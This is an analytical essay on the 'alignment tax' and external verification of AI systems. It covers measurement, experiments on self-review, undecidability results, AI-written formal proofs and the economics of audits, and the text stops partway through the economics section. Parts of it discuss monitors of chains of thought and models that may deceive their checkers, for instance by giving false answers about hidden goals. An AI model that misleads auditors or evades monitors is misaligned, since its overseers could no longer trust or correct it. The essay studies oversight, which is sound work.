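# The alignment tax and external verification of AI systems: is the cost necessary or avoidable?

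## What the alignment tax is and what counts as external verification

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building a similar system without that work. "Aligned" means, roughly, that the system tries to do what the people operating it want. The cost may be money, computing power, staff time, delay, or worse performance on some task. Part of it comes from checking whether the alignment work succeeded, which is called external verification when someone or something independent does it.

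People often conflate three questions about such checks: whether anyone needs an outside check, how much it has to cost, and who has to pay. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a check might be indispensable and cheap, or merely useful and so expensive that companies would buy it only if the law required it.

### Where the term comes from

The idea is older than the name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, set it out in February 2017 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that has since closed. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) he argued that aligning an advanced AI takes "extra code and extra testing" and rules out always doing things the fastest way. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to handle most kinds of intellectual work.)

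The full text, now on the Alignment Forum, compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project needs two years, the careful one needs at least three, and if the reckless one needs six, the careful one needs at least eight.

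Yudkowsky argues mostly by analogy. Engineers can't repair a space probe after launch, so they check it far more thoroughly beforehand. NASA has written almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line. These cases make the 50% figure look modest for anything that must work the first time, but they can't establish that AI is in that category. Yudkowsky also assumes that intelligent systems won't be aligned automatically, and a reader who doubts this has no reason to accept the rest of his argument.

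Checking was part of the idea of an alignment tax from the start. The delays Yudkowsky expected included longer and deeper test phases, human approval of every major action (which would limit how fast the work could go), and a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first.

On that page, Yudkowsky didn't call any of this a tax. The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is from August 2019, when the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave a talk titled "Current work in AI alignment" at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

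Christiano used the term fairly narrowly, for a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. The overview slide from the talk, which he shared in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), splits making AI go well into alignment, competence, and coping with AI's effects on the world. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that the tax applies only to the alignment branch. On that reading, testing whether a model does arithmetic correctly is ordinary quality control, while testing whether it misleads its users counts toward the tax. Real test suites mix the two, which is one reason nobody can calculate the tax directly from a company's accounts.

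Christiano saw two ways to respond. The first is to pay the tax. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, this could mean persuading individual companies or governments to accept it, or helping a whole group coordinate to accept it together. Shah put much policy work in this category because it improves the ability to pay. The second is to reduce the tax. Researchers can improve algorithms that are already easy to align until they compete with the rest, or make the algorithms developers already use easier to align.

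Outside checks are relevant to both halves of this scheme. They add to the tax, but if rival developers agree to pay it together, each needs a way to confirm that the others are paying, and an outside check is an obvious way to do that.

### The limiting cases

The word "tax" is slightly misleading, because no government collects the alignment tax and much of it isn't money. The entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion, makes this point and then describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so alignment is impossible in practice and the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. The entry places reality somewhere in between.

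The alignment tax may be negative, since alignment training sometimes makes a model better at things its users care about. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the old expectation of a significant tax looks increasingly doubtful. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* treats an infinite tax as another name for an unsolvable problem. It also says the tax is hard to measure in advance, because developers learn its true size only after they have found all their mistakes, and perhaps not even then. If a system works 99% of the time and fails badly in the other 1%, a precaution against the failure may have been worthwhile even if the failure never happened, but the money spent on it will seem wasted in retrospect.

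### How to measure it

Measuring the alignment tax requires some technical terms, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, explains in more detail. In pretraining, a model gains broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In fine-tuning with human feedback, people judge the model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning is the more general method of improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Inference is using a finished model to answer a question or do a task, and inference compute is the computing power this takes.

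Machine-learning researchers often use "alignment tax" for something they can compute from two test scores. The definition in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) is typical:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model after pretraining, and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after safety training. If the score falls from 70 to 67, the tax is 3 points.

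This formula is precise but nearly useless for outside checks, because an audit that leaves the model unchanged adds no tax, however many people and months it takes. The formula also contains no measure of safety, so a developer can reduce the tax by doing less alignment work. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, deals with the second problem by first fixing a safety target, such as a maximum rate of violations on a given test, and then asking how much capability the model loses in reaching it. Comparisons between models make sense only when the safety target is fixed in a way like this.

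Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, defines the alignment tax much more broadly. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he includes any additional cost of aligning a system and sorts these costs into three kinds.

A performance tax is a loss of ability on some task, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment, in researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who give feedback. Leike roughly guessed that this tax for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. He thought most of this spending didn't depend on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of a bigger project's cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. This time adds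 up because many of the steps have to happen in order: collecting prompts and demonstrations, fine-tuning, collecting comparisons, more training, then evaluation by people.

Leike's list has no separate heading for outside review, but its existing categories cover the costs. A reviewer's fees and the staff hours spent answering the reviewer's questions are development tax. The time spent waiting for the verdict is time-to-deployment tax. If the developer restricts the model in response, it may also perform worse for users, which is a performance tax.

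Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already distinguished similarly between performance, cost and date. He separated them because their relative importance depends on how AI progress unfolds. If it reaches a point where one project can suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, the date matters most, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI agents take over the economy gradually, over decades, a delay of 100 days hardly matters, but a permanently higher running cost does. A three-month outside review would therefore be a serious handicap in the first scenario, and a monitor that adds a little to the cost of every query would be a serious handicap in the second.

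#### Turning lost performance into compute

Points on a test are hard to compare with salaries or time, so Leike proposed compute as a common unit. If an aligned model needs T% more inference compute to recover the performance it lost, the tax is T%.

One way to use extra inference compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and the operator keeps the best. If an aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task to match the unaligned model's single answer, it uses twice as much inference compute, which is an alignment tax of 100%.

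Leike's second example contains an arithmetical slip, or at least an unstated assumption. If the aligned model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks and one run on the rest, it averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 runs per task, so the tax is 30%. Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%. That is right only if the four samples come on top of a first attempt, so that the hard tasks take five runs each and the average is 1.4. But if the first example worked that way too, the tax for best-of-2 would be 200%. Under his stated definition, the tax for best-of-n is the share of tasks that need it, multiplied by n − 1.

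The unit is useful because compute has a price, so a buyer can see what the aligned model will cost to run. But the examples leave out the cost of picking the best of the n answers. Repeated sampling also can't recover everything, such as an answer to a legitimate request that the model always refuses.

The significance of a percentage tax also depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a language model sold to businesses, because customers can switch to a competitor so easily. He contrasted this with AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory. If their untaxed work costs 1% of what the next model costs to develop, a 1,000% tax raises the total to only 11% of that development cost, which a developer could afford.

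### Training a model to be aligned and verifying that it is

The tax as described so far covers both training, which changes the model, and verification, which changes only what people know about it. A model could in principle be well aligned without anyone having checked, and a thorough check could show that an expensive training programme had failed.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between training and testing a model until the results meet their specifications. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the tests as evidence. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test, the pass doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere.

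Canale uses three terms to describe the resulting gap. Observed alignment is the value measured by the evaluation in use, audited alignment is the value found by an additional audit, and true alignment is the value someone would calculate if they knew of every failure. No one observes true alignment directly.

A toy model in the same paper illustrates the difference. At the start, the developer has found and corrected 15 failures, while 2 others are of a type the evaluation never detects. Observed alignment is 100%, because the developer has corrected every failure it can see. An audit with an 80% chance of catching each hidden failure would find 1.6 of them on average, which puts audited alignment at 15/16.6, or about 90%. True alignment is 15/17, or about 88%. Canale chose these numbers for illustration, so their size implies nothing about real models. More generally, an audit that misses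 some failures and raises no false alarms can only overstate alignment, though by less than the original test did. An audit that raises false alarms could err in either direction.

Some resources go toward making a model easier to check rather than better behaved. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could roughly match the ability of a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra inference compute this takes and the slight loss of ability it sometimes causes.

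### Independent of the model, or of the developer

Nothing in Canale's definition of an audit requires the auditor to work for someone else, and "external" is ambiguous on exactly this point.

A check can be independent of the model but not of its developer. Yudkowsky's second AI, built to inspect the first, and OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought don't rely on what the system reports about itself. In both cases, though, the developer builds the inspector, decides what it looks for, reads the results and chooses what to publish. Such checks guard against a model that is mistaken about itself or deceptive, but not against a developer who is careless or in a hurry to sell. Independence from the model also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky wanted the second AI to have different training data because two systems that learned from the same material may share the same blind spots.

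The other possibility is a check independent of the developer, where an outside reviewer examines the system or the evidence for its safety. This guards against the developer's wishful thinking and commercial pressure, but not necessarily against being misled by the model. If an outside laboratory asked a model whether it had hidden goals and believed the answer, its conclusion would still depend entirely on the model's word.

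The two kinds also place different burdens on the developer. A monitor that the developer runs takes engineering time and compute, but doesn't require sharing information outside the company. An outside reviewer needs access, which the developer has to weigh against its trade secrets, security and release date. Outsiders currently start with little information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public and official knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models as limited, particularly for systems that companies use only internally.

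Evidence for one kind of check is therefore not evidence for the other. A demonstration that models can't be trusted to grade themselves supports using a separate monitor, which the developer may be able to provide. Evidence that companies slant their safety claims supports using an outside reviewer, even if every model were honest.

### Three meanings of "structural necessity"

Calling the cost of external verification a structural necessity means claiming that it comes from the nature of the problem, not from how companies happen to work. That claim can mean at least three things, and each has its own test for whether the cost is avoidable.

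The strongest version of the claim that AI systems need external verification is that logic requires it. A proof would show that no system of a given kind can establish its own safety, whatever anyone invents later. A critic could reject that conclusion only by finding an error in the proof or showing that its assumptions don't hold for real systems. For instance, even if no method can verify every possible program, one may still reliably verify a particular program that its designers built to be easy to verify. Even a sound proof would show only that external verification is necessary. It could still cost little, and who should pay for it would be a separate question.

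A second version rests on incentives and information. A developer knows more about its system than outsiders do, and it gains from a favourable verdict. Outsiders therefore have little reason to rely on its self-assessment, even an honest one, because a dishonest one would look the same. Better alignment methods don't remove this problem, because a developer with a perfectly aligned model would still have to convince everyone else. The cost becomes avoidable if someone changes the incentives or the information, for example through liability that makes a false assurance ruinous, or disclosure full enough for anyone to repeat the tests. Those remedies have costs of their own, so "avoidable" here may only mean that a court or regulator bears the cost instead.

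The weakest version of the claim that the cost is necessary is that present methods require it. Developers pay for long evaluations and separate monitors because they have no cheaper way to find out what a model will do. A better method would make the cost avoidable, and Christiano's second response, reducing the tax, depends on finding one. Canale likewise notes that his measurements describe a particular risk, training method and evaluation, and that better methods can change them.

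The alignment tax could also rise as models become more capable. Leike reported that reusing data and code had cut OpenAI's alignment pipeline from about nine months to three, but he expected the same techniques to stop working on more capable models. He wanted other AI systems to help judge model work that people struggle to evaluate, and the infrastructure for doing that well was still under development when he wrote.

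## Logical and mathematical arguments that a system needs an outside check

There are two kinds of argument that an outside check is logically necessary. The first is philosophical: a judge who may be faulty can't certify their own judgement. This gives a reason to want a checker whose faults differ from the system's. The second uses theorems about what computer programs can determine about other programs. These theorems limit what can be completely proved, but the limits are the same for every checker, including an outside one.

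### The separation argument

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, gives the philosophical argument in a strong form. It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone or something has to judge whether an AI system follows its rules.
2. If the system judges itself, the same model produces both the behaviour and the verdict.
3. A fault that corrupts the behaviour can then corrupt the verdict too, so the system may break a rule without detecting it.
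4. The system can't fix this by judging its own verdicts, because the same fault can affect that judgement as well.
5. Judging must therefore be separate from the reasoning that it judges.

Sawaf argues that self-evaluation wouldn't be enough even if a system caught every one of its own harmful responses, because nobody could confirm from the inside that the evaluation was sound. A perfect system and a badly broken one might both report that everything was fine.

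Sawaf also argues that governance, by definition, takes two parties, as refereeing and licensing do. A football team can't referee its own match, and drivers can't issue their own licences. This may be right about the word, but it leaves open how well self-checking works, just as lacking a licence leaves open how well someone drives.

Steps 3 and 4 matter more, and they prove less than step 5 needs. A fault that can corrupt both the behaviour and the verdict won't necessarily corrupt both every time, just as people often catch mistakes when they proofread their own work. Sawaf allows two exceptions: an evaluator that is trivially independent of what it evaluates, like a thermostat in a room, and an evaluator whose failures are independent of the system's. Neither applies to an AI system judging itself, Sawaf says, because its failures are "correlated by construction". But correlation comes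 in degrees, and the system's verdict on itself can range from nearly worthless when the correlation is strong to decent evidence when it is weak. So the argument rules out a guarantee from self-review, but it doesn't rule out learning something from it.

Step 4 also applies to an outside judge, which can't certify its own judgement. Adding a second judge to check the first raises the same problem. An outside check helps only to the extent that the judge and the system are unlikely to be wrong about the same things.

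"Separate" is ambiguous here too. Sawaf sometimes means separate from the model, sometimes from the hardware it runs on, and sometimes from the company. A developer's own monitor, built on a different model, would largely satisfy the five steps. Sawaf wants much more than that. He proposes a judgement layer between the AI system and its users that sees every prompt and response before either takes effect, applies rules set by governments, and doesn't depend on the operator to build, host or maintain it. This would be expensive because it would run on every interaction. To justify it, Sawaf needs the further premise that nobody should trust companies to judge themselves, which is a claim about incentives, not logic.

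### Experiments on models reviewing their own output

Researchers can test how far a model's faults carry over into its self-review. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, ran 144 sequences in which a language model revised its own answer for ten rounds. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all small and cheap even when they came out. The tasks covered arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. In half the sequences the model worked only from its previous answer, and in the other half it also got a single outside check in the third round, such as one calculation or one fact.

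DeVilling mainly measured how much the text changed from one round to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change. Without outside input, the average change fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a drop of 55%. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On arithmetic and coding, where DeVilling could score the answers, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. In the sequences with an outside check, change rose by 28% just after the check, from 0.148 to 0.190.

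The headline figures are less informative than they look. A model that has found the right answer ought to stop changing it, so a fall in editing isn't bad in itself, although DeVilling reports that wrong answers stabilized too. The models were also told to improve their answers without adding new information, which would discourage changes regardless of their ability. The 28% rebound is in the amount of rewriting, not accuracy, and almost any new input, including a wrong one, might have prompted some rewriting.

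The accuracy result is more useful, and it agrees with earlier studies reviewed in *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). In those studies, models didn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Their performance often got worse when they tried, and apparent improvements vanished once the researchers removed the feedback. Most of this evidence comes from models from 2024 or earlier, and DeVilling leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models. The outside help can also be modest. In DeVilling's experiment it was a single calculation, simple enough for a pocket calculator.

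### Why shared blind spots matter

Liu and colleagues also explain why asking a model the same question many times has limited value. Comparing the answers can expose errors that come from chance, because they appear in only some answers, but it can't expose errors that training built into the model, because those appear in every answer.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a check misses half of all errors, and the developer adds a second check that also misses half. If the two checks miss errors independently, then the second one catches half of what got past the first, and 25% of errors remain. If they have identical blind spots, the second catches nothing new and 50% remain. More generally, if each check misses a share $m$ of errors and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

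$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

For example, with $m = 0.5$ and a correlation of 0.4, 35% of errors remain. Ten independent checks of this quality would leave about 0.1% of errors, while ten identical ones would leave 50%.

A less accurate second check can therefore be more useful if it is independent of the first. If the original check misses 50% of errors, adding an independent check that misses 70% leaves 35% undetected. Adding a duplicate of the original doubles the running cost and still leaves 50%. A second copy of the same model usually falls between these two cases, because it shares the errors that come from training but not the ones that come from chance.

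The second check does not have to belong to another organisation. A developer that runs a model's code against a good set of tests has a check with quite different faults from the model's, while an outside laboratory that uses the same model to grade that model's transcripts may have a check with nearly the same faults. Nobody observes the correlation between the two checks' errors directly, because the errors that matter most for estimating it are the ones that both checks missed. Testers can plant known errors and count how many get past both checks, but the result only applies to errors like the planted ones.

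### Rice's theorem

The mathematical arguments begin with the halting problem, which is to predict whether a program will eventually stop (halt) or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. Suppose such a predictor existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. It would run forever if the prediction was that it would halt, and halt if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

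In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, and not on how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, such as never doing harm.

The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the general version. For safety it goes like this:

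1. Take any program P and any input w. The aim is to find out whether P halts on w.
2. Build an agent that responds to every request by first running P on w, without doing anything else. If that run ever finishes, the agent deletes the user's files.
3. The agent does harm exactly if P halts on w.
4. Give the agent to the perfect safety checker. If the verdict is "unsafe", P halts on w. If the verdict is "safe", it never does.
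5. The checker has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect safety checker.

The impossibility result depends on the words "for every program". A program that only prints "hello" deletes no files, and confirming this doesn't require solving the halting problem. A checker can also be right every time it returns "safe" if it is allowed to return "don't know" in hard cases. In practice, an auditor would refuse to approve an agent that runs a long, unexplained program before every action.

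### Recent results on unverifiability

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply ideas like these to AI alignment. Their conclusions sound sweeping, so the assumptions deserve attention.

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of an AI system is coNP-complete, even if the standard allows a small amount of error. One harmful response proves that a system is unsafe, but proving that it is safe may require ruling out harmful responses to every possible input. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve coNP-complete problems quickly in general. With inputs of 100 bits, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion per second would need 40 trillion years.

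Yao assumes that the system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and that "safe" means safe on every input, not just on average. The first assumption makes the problem hard because the system's behavior on some inputs then gives no information about its behavior on the others. Real models do have regularities, although nobody knows how far to rely on them.

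Yao also claims that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. The argument is that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, but teaching a rule requires a comprehensive set of examples, which only someone who already had the full rule could produce. This argument is much weaker than the complexity result. Machine learning is useful because models often generalise correctly from examples that aren't comprehensive. They may fail to do so for safety, but that has to be tested by experiment.

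Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable all at once. A sound procedure never approves a misaligned system. A general one covers every input and approves every aligned system. A tractable one runs in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal also argues that giving up any one of these properties makes the other two achievable. For instance, existing tools can soundly verify some properties of small networks over a limited range of inputs.

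Two of Agarwal's conditions contradict each other, at least in the March 2026 version. The first is that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The second is that two systems can give the same output for every possible input and still differ in alignment because their internals differ. The main conclusion doesn't need the second condition. For systems as flexible as general-purpose computers, Rice's theorem alone rules out a procedure with all three features.

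Gumbau Mezquita's results go furthest, and they depend on what the verifier has to cover:

- For a system with unlimited inputs and memory, safety is undecidable, by Rice's theorem.
- For one fixed, finite system, it is decidable but can be intractable. A computer with $n$ bits of memory and no new input has at most $2^n$ states, so an inspector who watched for that many steps would see everything it will ever do. The worst cases are PSPACE-hard, which means that no known method solves them in a reasonable time. This assumes that stating the safety requirement takes a very expressive logical language.
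- For all possible finite systems at once, safety is undecidable again. This is Gumbau Mezquita's reply to a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to escape Rice's theorem by building only AI systems that are certain to halt.
- For a system that rewrites itself, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. This assumes that the rewriting process can turn at least some safe systems into unsafe ones.

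Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the result on self-modification that only a system that has stopped changing can have a permanent certificate. This doesn't follow. A program could rewrite itself every night so that it prints the next day's date. It would never stop changing, but it is easy to prove that it would only ever print dates. Although this program is very narrow, it shows that continual change doesn't by itself rule out a lasting guarantee, and that restricting the permitted changes may be enough. Gumbau Mezquita accepts elsewhere that such restrictions avoid the theorem but sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement.

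Agarwal and Gumbau Mezquita also argue that because any checker can look at only finitely many examples of behaviour, a system could behave perfectly on whatever inputs the tester picks and badly on others. This limit applies to testing, but not to every checker that finishes in a reasonable time, because a checker can also read the program. Agarwal's own example is a sorting procedure, which someone can prove correct for infinitely many lists without trying any of them. The argument still matters in practice for large neural networks, because nobody can yet read them well enough to replace most testing with proof.

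Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews much of this literature and is sympathetic to its conclusions, but points out that these are worst-case results. They limit the prospects for a general procedure that works in open-ended conditions, but don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

### Whether the theorems favour an outsider

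The proofs of these theorems don't depend on who runs the checking algorithm, so they don't show that AI systems need external verification, although people sometimes cite them as a reason. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker whether it is part of the agent, a program at the same company, or a program on a government inspector's laptop. Any argument from these theorems that self-assessment is worthless would apply equally to outside review.

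Gumbau Mezquita argues that if a second AI supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on, the top supervisor is always left uncertified, however many there are. A supervisor much weaker than the system it checks can't represent everything that system might do, so it will miss some violations. A supervisor strong enough to do so is subject to the same theorems as the system, so someone would have to verify it too.

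Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Gumbau Mezquita also uses, is the best candidate for a real difference between inside and outside checks. A consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A stronger system can prove it, so here an outside check can do what an inside one can't. But anyone who doubts the weaker system has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger one, which includes all the same assumptions and more. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would reassure nobody, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. The theorem is also about formal consistency, which is a very different matter from whether a language model misleads its users.

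The theorems support the conclusion that neither a developer nor an outside inspector can offer a complete guarantee for an unrestricted AI system. The case for outside checks must therefore rest on other grounds, such as developers' incentives or the chance that outsiders' errors are independent of developers' errors.

### Settling for less than complete proof

Most safety engineering never had complete guarantees, so the practical question is what weaker ones cost. Agarwal describes the statistical option. If a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from the ones a system will meet in use, and the true failure rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean tests that a tester needs to be 95% confident that the rate is below $\varepsilon$:

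$$n \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses takes about 3,000 tests. Once in a million takes 3 million, and once in a billion, the level Yao considers necessary for highly capable systems, takes 3 billion. The number of tests needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the safety demanded, so testing is practical for ordinary faults but not for very rare catastrophes. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service that answers a billion queries daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which outside reviewers often can't establish.

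In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues look for a short "driver's test" that a person could give any robot to find out whether it shares the person's values. They represent values as a reward function, which assigns a score to each situation. A robot is exactly aligned if its behaviour earns the highest possible total score under the person's reward function, and approximately aligned if its score falls short by no more than a set amount, wherever it starts.

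Suppose a person scores driving routes by adding 1 point for each minute saved and subtracting 1 for each risky manoeuvre. Route A saves 3 minutes with 1 risky manoeuvre and scores 2. Route B saves 5 minutes with 4 risky manoeuvres and scores 1, so the person prefers A. A robot that also adds 1 point per minute saved will prefer A as long as it subtracts more than two-thirds of a point per risky manoeuvre, so its values don't need to match the person's exactly. Asking each robot to choose between A and B is enough to identify every one that would choose wrongly between them. More routes produce more questions of this kind, but the tester can drop any whose answers follow from the others.

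Brown and colleagues prove that a short test of this kind can establish exact alignment if the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise its own reward, and if that reward is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. The tester must also be able to ask about the robot's rewards or its preferences between courses of action. If the tester can ask only which action the robot would take, exact verification is impossible. But a tester who can design the test environments needs to observe the robot in only two of them to cover an infinite family of environments.

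This contrasts with the impossibility results because the assumptions differ. A rational robot with a simple reward function behaves so regularly that a few answers reveal all the rest. Yao assumes roughly the opposite. Large language models are somewhere between the two, and nobody has shown that they have anything as simple as a weighted sum of known features. Questions about a robot's rewards or preferences also work only if the answers are true, which a test for deception can't assume.

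### Proofs that are hard to find and easy to check

A necessary check can still take little work. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, finding a mathematical proof may take years, but once it is fully written out, a small program can check each step mechanically.

This matters for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. The traditional objection is the cost, which almost nobody could afford. Experts spent 20 person-years writing 200,000 lines of proof for the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

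Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because writing proofs is an unusually safe job for a language model. If the model makes something up, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People need to trust only the checker, which is small enough to verify separately. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a working example in which software translates real cryptographic code into Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. AI systems then write the correctness proofs, and Lean checks them. People still have to trust the translation and the specification.

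Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest result so far. Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem to have its Claude models prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and in the process Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

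The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is not an exact one, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that they cover 239 specified starting points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of the computer rather than a physical one. Still, the proofs span 123 libraries, and not long ago verifying just one of them might have been a research project.

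Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to write a version that a computer can check, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. This allows a very pure form of external verification, because a sceptic needs only a computer and a copy of the proof to run the checker, and doesn't have to trust Claude or Anthropic.

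An AI system could in principle do the same for its own actions. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code, in which the system must attach a proof of safety before it acts. Checking the proofs remains quick and takes little computation, but the system has to find them, and it can't take a safe action if the proof would be too long. Part of the burden of verification then becomes a loss of performance.

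### Why "aligned" is harder to specify than "cannot crash"

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to choose the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line. Stating formally that a program never crashes takes more work, but each machine instruction has a precise meaning, so engineers can define what counts as a crash and expect to agree.

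Agarwal compares AI systems with medical devices and aircraft controls, where engineers define a target, measure how far the device departs from it, and justify a tolerance. Alignment has no such target, so calling a system "99% aligned" has no clear meaning. Agarwal considers the lack of a target permanent, because human values and intentions resist complete formalisation.

Großmann gives several reasons why the target is hard to define. People disagree about what AI systems should do, and it is difficult to find out what any one person wants. Values also change over time, and AI systems may themselves change them. New facts can also make safe behavior dangerous. For example, an AI system might help a drug company improve how two proteins bind, and a new pathogen might later turn out to depend on a closely related interaction. The same help would then be dangerous, even though the system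 had not changed. A specification written before the pathogen was known could not have mentioned it.

Some safety requirements are much easier to state. Engineers can specify that an AI agent's software must never send data outside a given network, or never run a program without permission. With AI-written proofs, verifying the code that enforces such rules may take little work. Verified code would limit the damage a model with bad intentions could do, though it wouldn't show that the model's intentions are good. People would then mainly need to examine the specification, since a developer that writes its own can pick one that is easy to satisfy.

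## Economic models of who pays for safety and when

The theorems about verification apply equally to developers and outside inspectors, so they give no reason to prefer one to the other. Incentives might, because a developer that wants to sell its system has reasons to skip checks and to exaggerate the ones it ran. Economic models help work out when developers act on those reasons and who ends up paying.

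### Buyers who can't see safety

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof argued that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, both kinds sell at the same price. Sellers of bad cars ("lemons") may then drive everyone else out of the market, as *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) explains. Economists call this adverse selection.

AI systems could have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers would pay $100 for a carefully made system and $40 for a careless one. The careful one costs $80 to make and the careless one costs $30. If half the systems on sale are careful and nobody can tell which, buyers will pay no more than the average value, $70. Careful developers lose $10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then expect every system to be careless and pay only $40. Nobody sells careful systems, even though each is worth $20 more to buyers than it costs to make.

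Announcing that its system is safe doesn't help a careful developer, because a careless one can say the same for free.

If sellers could prove their quality at no cost, all but the worst would do so, and buyers could tell them apart. The best seller would disclose first, then the second best would disclose to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and so on down the line. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews why this often fails in practice. Sellers disclose selectively, bury bad news, or make the product too complicated to compare with others. For example, an AI developer can publish only the benchmarks on which its model does well.

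Forcing developers to publish everything isn't a simple solution either, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and proposes that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

In the example, suppose an audit costs $15 and careful systems always pass. A careful developer now sells at $100, pays $80 to make the system and $15 for the audit, and keeps $5. It can afford any fee below $20.

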